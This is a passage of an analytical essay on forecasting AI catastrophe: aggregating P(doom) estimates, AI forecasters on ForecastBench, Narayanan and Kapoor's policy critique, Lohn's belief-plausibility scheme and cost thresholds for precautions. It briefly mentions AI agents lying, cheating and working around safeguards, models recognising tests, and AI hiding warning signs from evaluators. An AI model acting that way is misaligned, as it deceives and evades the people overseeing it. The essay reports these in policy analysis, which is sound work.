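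The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are, but it can depend heavily on who takes part. If six people say 0.12% and five say 20%, the median is 0.12%. Replacing one sceptic with someone who says 20% raises it to 20%. So anyone who reports the median of a divided group should also explain how the organisers chose its members.

If a single number is necessary, the arithmetic mean is the more defensible choice for two camps this far apart, because the main question is which camp's view of AI is right. Weighting the camps equally still needs a justification, since the study deliberately recruited equal numbers from each. The mean in this example is 10%, but nobody gave that forecast. A panel in which everyone said 10% would have the same mean, but its members would agree about the danger, and finding out which of them had the better model would be much less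 useful. Reports should therefore show the whole distribution of answers next to any combined figure.

### What AI forecasters can and cannot add

AI systems can answer far more test questions than a person can. Half the questions in ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, are generated from data such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between several systems and superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models.

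ForecastBench converts a Brier score into an index with the formula (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. According to Harford, by October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. The top two scores both correspond to a Brier score of about 0.097. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in the institute's own expert survey, published that February, the median superforecaster did not expect AI to beat the superforecasters' score until 2028, and the median expert did not expect it until 2030.

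Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in this comparison, but several of its objections are sound. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which helps. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy the market prices they see.

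*The Copier Line* (Dominus, a pseudonym, 2026) compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions with the market price they had been given, and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price. None reliably beat it after correcting for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on these questions without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, so these results cast more doubt on what the market questions measure than on whether the best AI has caught up with them.

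A live contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so choosing bots by their records worked much better here than weighting them all equally.

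de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, changed his mind after writing a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the results support him. On ordinary questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people.

An AI system can also be tested on thousands of resolved questions, which few people have time to answer. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so over time the results could show whether events to which a system gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. They could not show that its 1% for human extinction is right, because the questions concern elections, prices and sport, which have plenty of past cases, and none is about an AI taking control of the world, which has never happened.

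Forecasters already seem to be less accurate on less ordinary questions. Alexander reports that about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. He also notes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but AI had solved one by November.

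Agreement between AI systems is also weaker evidence than it looks. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two systems put the chance of halving the rate of common colds by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5–10%. This shows that the systems reason much as a good human forecaster does, but nobody will know until 2040 whether all three were right. AI models learn from much of the same text, including past arguments about AI risk, so similar P(doom) estimates from several models are not independent evidence.

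AI makes the other checks much cheaper. Alexander's forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, researchers could ask an AI system about every step of an argument for catastrophe, word each question several ways, and look for contradictions that would take a human panel months to find.

When Alexander asked the same two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, they put its probability at 1% and 2.2%. He supports the idea and decided that the question was too unusual for their forecasts to count for much. He may be right, but anyone who dislikes a forecast can make the same objection. People who plan to rely on AI forecasters should decide which kinds of question to trust them on before seeing their forecasts.

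## Whether estimates of AI catastrophe should guide policy

A government that acts on a forecast of AI catastrophe has to be able to defend the forecast to the people its policy burdens. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think no government could. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that the published estimates are guesses that look like measurements. They accept such forecasts as academic research and welcome forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects. But they object to using P(doom), the estimated probability of AI catastrophe, to justify laws, especially those that restrict AI development.

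### Numbers without a method

They think a forecaster can defend a probability to a doubter in only three ways: by counting similar past cases, by deriving it from a theory both accept, or by asking the doubter to trust the forecaster's judgment. In their view, all three fail for forecasts of extinction caused by AI.

People have proposed comparing AI catastrophe to past cases such as animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They admit that no event has a single correct set of comparisons. The choice might change an estimate for car accidents by 20%, but for an AI catastrophe in the coming year, counting from the start of AI research instead of the start of human existence changes the estimate by a factor of more than 4,000.

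A probability can be useful even when precedents are few. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% by February 11, while some commentators were still telling readers that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on February 24. Anyone who followed the forecast could see the danger growing. But an invasion was much easier to forecast than AI extinction, because countries have often invaded their neighbours and satellites could photograph the troops.

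A good theory lets astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids. They can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts to the rare large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems escape control. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, so critics can see which estimate they dispute, but the probability of each step is still a guess.

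The remaining basis for estimating the risk is forecasters' judgment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

They also doubt that track records could show which forecasters to trust. Errors about very small probabilities barely change a forecaster's score, and by their calculation it would take about a hundred million questions to show reliably that a forecaster who never says less than 1% is worse than one who always knows the true chance. The number is so high because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough.

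Officials who refuse to use numbers have to use words, which can hide disagreement. In 1951, US intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped write the warning, later found that his colleagues had meant anything from 20% to 80%. Numbers can also mislead. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she gave a P(doom) of 15% and called herself an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

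Some critics of these estimates suspect that most are too high, because people worried about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or take up forecasting. If officials must use an estimate, these critics would prefer that it come from superforecasters, because trained generalists have made more accurate forecasts than specialists in other fields. Results so far from a tournament that compared superforecasters with specialists don't support that preference, since neither group was clearly more accurate overall.

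### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly would take something valuable from researchers and small companies. If they complained, an official who could cite only somebody's hunch that the chance of catastrophe is 10% would have no good answer.

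People exposed to the risk can make a similar complaint. If a company trains a system that might kill them, it puts them at risk because of its own belief that the system is safe, which they can also reasonably reject. The principle therefore doesn't settle which side has to justify its position. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Governments do the same for most new products, but they require the makers of medicines and nuclear reactors to demonstrate safety first.

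In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, one reader objected that uncertainty weakens arguments against restricting AI development as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The claim that they would increase the risk is easier to defend, because people can know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. For example, we know that removing smoke alarms makes fires deadlier, even if we don't know how often houses burn.

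In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to backfire. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful AI, they argue, a failure at one of them does more damage, and everyone else is less able to defend themselves. They concede that wide access to AI could also make a superintelligence harder to contain. Whether restrictions raise or lower the risk therefore depends on which view of AI is right, which is disputed.

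The same essay calls catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers never intended and cause a disaster, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. The 2% was above the 1% at which an international warning network issues a notice, and astronomers used some of the world's best telescopes to track the asteroid. A probability that reflects ignorance can therefore justify modest measures, particularly those that reduce the ignorance. However, the astronomers could show how they had calculated the 2%, which no one can do for P(doom).

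In the latest restatement of their position, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. But they argue that a rule needs a stronger justification if it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who would not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They add that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading would delay it by only a few months, because rivals catch up. This is a serious objection to relying on such limits against criminals and terrorists, the essay's main subject, but it has less force against the fear that a leading company will lose control of its own system.

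### Rules of evidence that may be too slow

Ajeya Cotra, whose time-horizon forecast for 2026 has held up well, strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger of AI but sympathises with their caution. In *Science and speculation* (2026), she compares science to a court. Courts exclude rumours about a defendant even though a rumour can be evidence. Science also admits only some kinds of evidence, which lets people with very different priors agree on what it establishes. She thinks that if governments relied less on science, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to pass careful AI laws.

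Waiting for scientific consensus can delay action. Cotra gives the example of Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much the Earth would warm from human carbon dioxide emissions, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. The example shows how slowly consensus can form, but it also shows the limits of early speculation as a guide to policy. Arrhenius had the mechanism right, but he expected the warming to take centuries and to be welcome, so a government that trusted him would have had little reason to act.

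AI may not leave that much time. In 2025, METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat it with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their usual tasks without AI. Cotra thinks that for AI, science's conservative rules have "a serious chance of getting us killed". She still hopes researchers can agree on enough to support serious technical standards in time, though she doesn't say how likely she thinks this is. They already have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards, and each new model gives them more to study.

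Governments could require strong evidence for some AI policies without requiring it for all of them, as courts do for different legal decisions. Police need less evidence for a search warrant than a prosecutor needs for a conviction, because a mistaken search does less harm than a mistaken prison sentence. A government could likewise require fairly little evidence before it makes companies test their models, and much more before it stops them from building new ones.

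### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants experts to report how much evidence they have along with a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) explains the idea with a six-sided die. An observer has seen three of the faces, one with a star and two blank, and has to estimate how likely the die is to land on a star.

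You know of only one star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls *belief*. You know that two faces are blank, so at most four can have stars, and the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so a reasonable *probability* is 1/3.

To apply this to AI, an expert divides 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

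belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N).

Two experts can both report 25% and mean very different things:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert with full evidence | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost no evidence | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

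Lohn shows that even the sceptics and the worried participants in the 2023 study, whose initial median estimates were about 0.1% and 25%, could have had the same belief in catastrophe. If both groups put that belief (C) at 0.05%, the sceptics would need a belief against catastrophe (N) of about 50%, and the worried participants one of 0.15%. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. But nobody asked participants for these two values, and the reasons they gave suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

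The distinction affects the result when an official combines two opinions. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If their opinions are independent and they have no view about the remaining 85% and 80%, Lohn's method gives a combined belief of 32%. If both instead assign the remainder to safety, a standard rule gives 4%. Lohn acknowledges that other rules give other answers, and that officials should be as sceptical of these numbers as of probabilities.

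A Bayesian would object that you still need a probability to make a choice. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the die lands on a star. The ticket is worth 17 cents if you go by belief and 67 cents if you go by plausibility, so you can't decide from those values whether to buy it. With a probability of 1/3, it is worth 33 cents and you shouldn't buy it, but that probability depends on the assumption that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. If you instead gave each hidden face a 50% chance of having a star, the probability would be 42% and you should buy the ticket.

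For the expert with almost no evidence, the same change of assumption raises the estimate from 25% to about 50%. This expert's estimate comes almost entirely from the assumption rather than from evidence.

An official could use a decision rule instead of odds, but the simple rules work badly. An official who acted on plausibility would have to treat every disaster that nobody has ruled out, such as an alien invasion, as nearly certain, while one who acted on belief would ignore every danger until someone had direct evidence of it. A rule that chooses a point between belief and plausibility assigns each danger a number that functions as a probability.

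Lohn's proposal is more helpful when the official can wait. If the official has to make a single decision today, a well-supported 25% and a poorly supported 25% lead to the same choice. But more research would barely change the well-supported estimate and could move the other almost anywhere, so a poorly supported 25% is a much better reason to pay for research. Collecting this information also takes little extra effort, since Lohn suggests adding two questions, one about the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and one about the strength of the evidence against it.

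### Likelihood and confidence

Climate scientists already report the strength of their evidence separately from the likelihood of an outcome. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale for each. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and rises with the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. Likelihood runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%) to "virtually certain" (at least 99%). A Canadian climate assessment that uses the same scales notes in *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report* that the boundaries are fuzzy.

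The scales have not fully solved the problem even for climate. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three IPCC reports, notes criticism that the difference between the scales remains unclear and that authors have applied them inconsistently.

The likelihood scale would work badly for AI catastrophe because its categories overlap and are coarse at the low end. "Unlikely" covers 0% to 33%, so it describes both the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and the worried participants' 20%. Both groups could sign a statement that catastrophe is "unlikely (low confidence)", but it would barely help an official decide how much to spend on prevention.

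The *International AI Safety Report*, the closest thing AI has to the IPCC's reports, avoids the problem by giving no probability. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it could lead to human extinction. The previous edition (2025) called the probability "particularly contested".

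Bengio and colleagues explain that experts disagree about how capable AI systems will become, whether the systems will tend to use their capabilities against people, and where people will deploy them. They review the evidence on each question and found, for example, that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, but could not yet work independently for long enough to escape human control. Their evidence ends in December 2025, and the time horizons METR reports have grown about fivefold since then.

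This approach has a clear advantage over averaging P(doom) estimates, because readers can see which part of the argument new evidence affects. It also let people with opposed views work on one document. Hinton and Narayanan were both senior advisers and Kapoor was one of the writers, though the three would probably not have agreed on a P(doom) estimate.

Describing a risk as disputed doesn't help an official compare it with other risks. Bengio and colleagues say that governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may be useless or harmful and waiting may leave people exposed. The severity of this dilemma depends partly on the probability of catastrophe, which they leave out. They could have shown the whole range of forecasts and labelled it "low confidence" without requiring the contributors to agree. They already use forecasts of AI's capabilities from the Forecasting Research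 Institute.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Officials do not need to know the probability of a catastrophe exactly, only whether it is above the point at which a precaution becomes worthwhile. If a precaution costs *c* and removes a share *r* of the risk of a loss *L*, it is worth taking when the probability *p* is higher than

p* = c / (r × L).

For a rough example, count only the 8 billion people now alive and value each life at $1 million. The loss is then $8,000 trillion, about 70 times the world's yearly output. The costs and effects of these three precautions are invented:

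| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it above | At 0.12% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | $20 billion | 1% | 0.025% | yes | yes |
| A pause of a few years | $20 trillion | 10% | 2.5% | no | yes |
| A permanent ban | $1,000 trillion | 50% | 25% | no | no |

The estimates of the median sceptic and the median worried participant differ by a factor of more than 160, but here the two make the same choices about testing and a ban. They disagree only about the pause. At the worried participant's 20%, the pause prevents an expected loss of $160 trillion, eight times its cost. At the sceptic's 0.12%, it prevents an expected loss of just under $1 trillion, about a twentieth of its cost.

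Averaging their forecasts doesn't settle the choice, because the arithmetic mean of 10% favours the pause and the geometric mean of the odds, 1.7%, does not. Another way to approach the decision is to ask how much trust in the worried side would be enough. If an official thinks that one of the two forecasts is right, the pause is worthwhile as soon as the worried forecast has about a 12% chance of being the right one:

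0.12 × 20% + 0.88 × 0.12% ≈ 2.5%.

The other numbers can matter as much as the probability. If the pause removes only 1% of the risk, its threshold rises to 25% and the worried participant should reject it too. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions make a catastrophe more likely, no P(doom) would justify them. Forecasters estimate the effects of policies much less often than they estimate P(doom). The Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues is an exception, because its experts estimated the risks with and without practical precautions.

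Published estimates can also be the wrong input for the formula, which needs the probability of a catastrophe *without* the precaution. Most people's P(doom) includes a guess about what governments will do. Someone who says 2% because they expect a pause might say 20% without one. An official who compared that 2% with the threshold would wrongly conclude that the pause was unnecessary.

How to value the loss is a moral question. If counting future generations makes the loss a thousand times greater, the threshold for the pause drops to 0.0025% and even the median sceptic should support it. If the loss is infinite, any precaution that reduces the risk is worth any finite sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is sufficient reason to believe in God. They are right that no government could follow that rule, but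 the example above doesn't depend on it because the loss there is finite.

### Policies that suit either estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to avoid these calculations by choosing policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. *AI as Normal Technology* lists several, including funding for research on AI's risks, transparency rules for developers, legal protection for whistleblowers, mandatory accident reports and early warning systems. Most of them would also help against fraud, cyberattacks and other harms that few people consider speculative.

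In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but hire experts, set up secure testing, and give themselves flexible legal powers in case they need to act. These preparations take years, so a government that waited for clear evidence would start too late. Winter and Bullock think spending on them would be justified even if there were a 95% chance that it would be wasted.

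That last claim is an expected-value calculation too, and it relies on their assumption that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution within ten years. No policy is sound at every probability. The least worried sceptic ended the 2023 study with an estimate of one in a million. At that probability, the testing programme in the table would cost $20 billion to prevent an expected loss of $80 million from an existential catastrophe. That sceptic could still support the programme for the smaller disasters it might prevent.

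A government could also decide in advance what evidence would trigger a stricter rule. Suppose both sides consider a discovery 20 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That discovery would raise the sceptic's estimate to just under 2.5%, the level at which the pause becomes worthwhile. A second, independent discovery of the same strength would raise it far above that level. The two sides could therefore agree today to pause after two such discoveries, without agreeing on the present risk. But they would have to agree on what the discoveries mean, and in the 2023 study even the best shared crux barely changed the typical sceptic's estimate.

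Waiting for the evidence also means giving up protection, and the two sides disagree about how much. If the risk is 20%, spread evenly over the next ten years, delaying the pause for two years gives up protection worth $32 trillion, more than the pause would cost. The same delay gives up only about $0.2 trillion if the risk is 0.12%. The delay would be more harmful if AI systems learned to hide the signs that evaluators were waiting for.

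For this reason, a pause can't be made acceptable at both estimates the way testing can. Winter and Bullock think a moratorium would be bad policy and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, but they ask its supporters to back their proposals in the meantime. A worried person can agree to do so and still find the proposals badly inadequate, because in the example testing reduces a 20% risk only to 19.8%.

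A compromise between the two sides could be worse than either side's policy. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of open models, which help defenders if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government that restricted open models only slightly might weaken defenders without doing enough to contain a superintelligence.

When no option suits both estimates, a government could choose the one whose worst mistake would be smaller. In the example, pausing when the sceptic is right wastes about $19 trillion, and failing to pause when the worried person is right loses about $140 trillion, so this rule favours the pause. But the rule takes no account of how likely each side is to be right, so whoever makes the most alarming forecast has the most influence. Officials would also need to judge when the risk had fallen far enough to end the pause.
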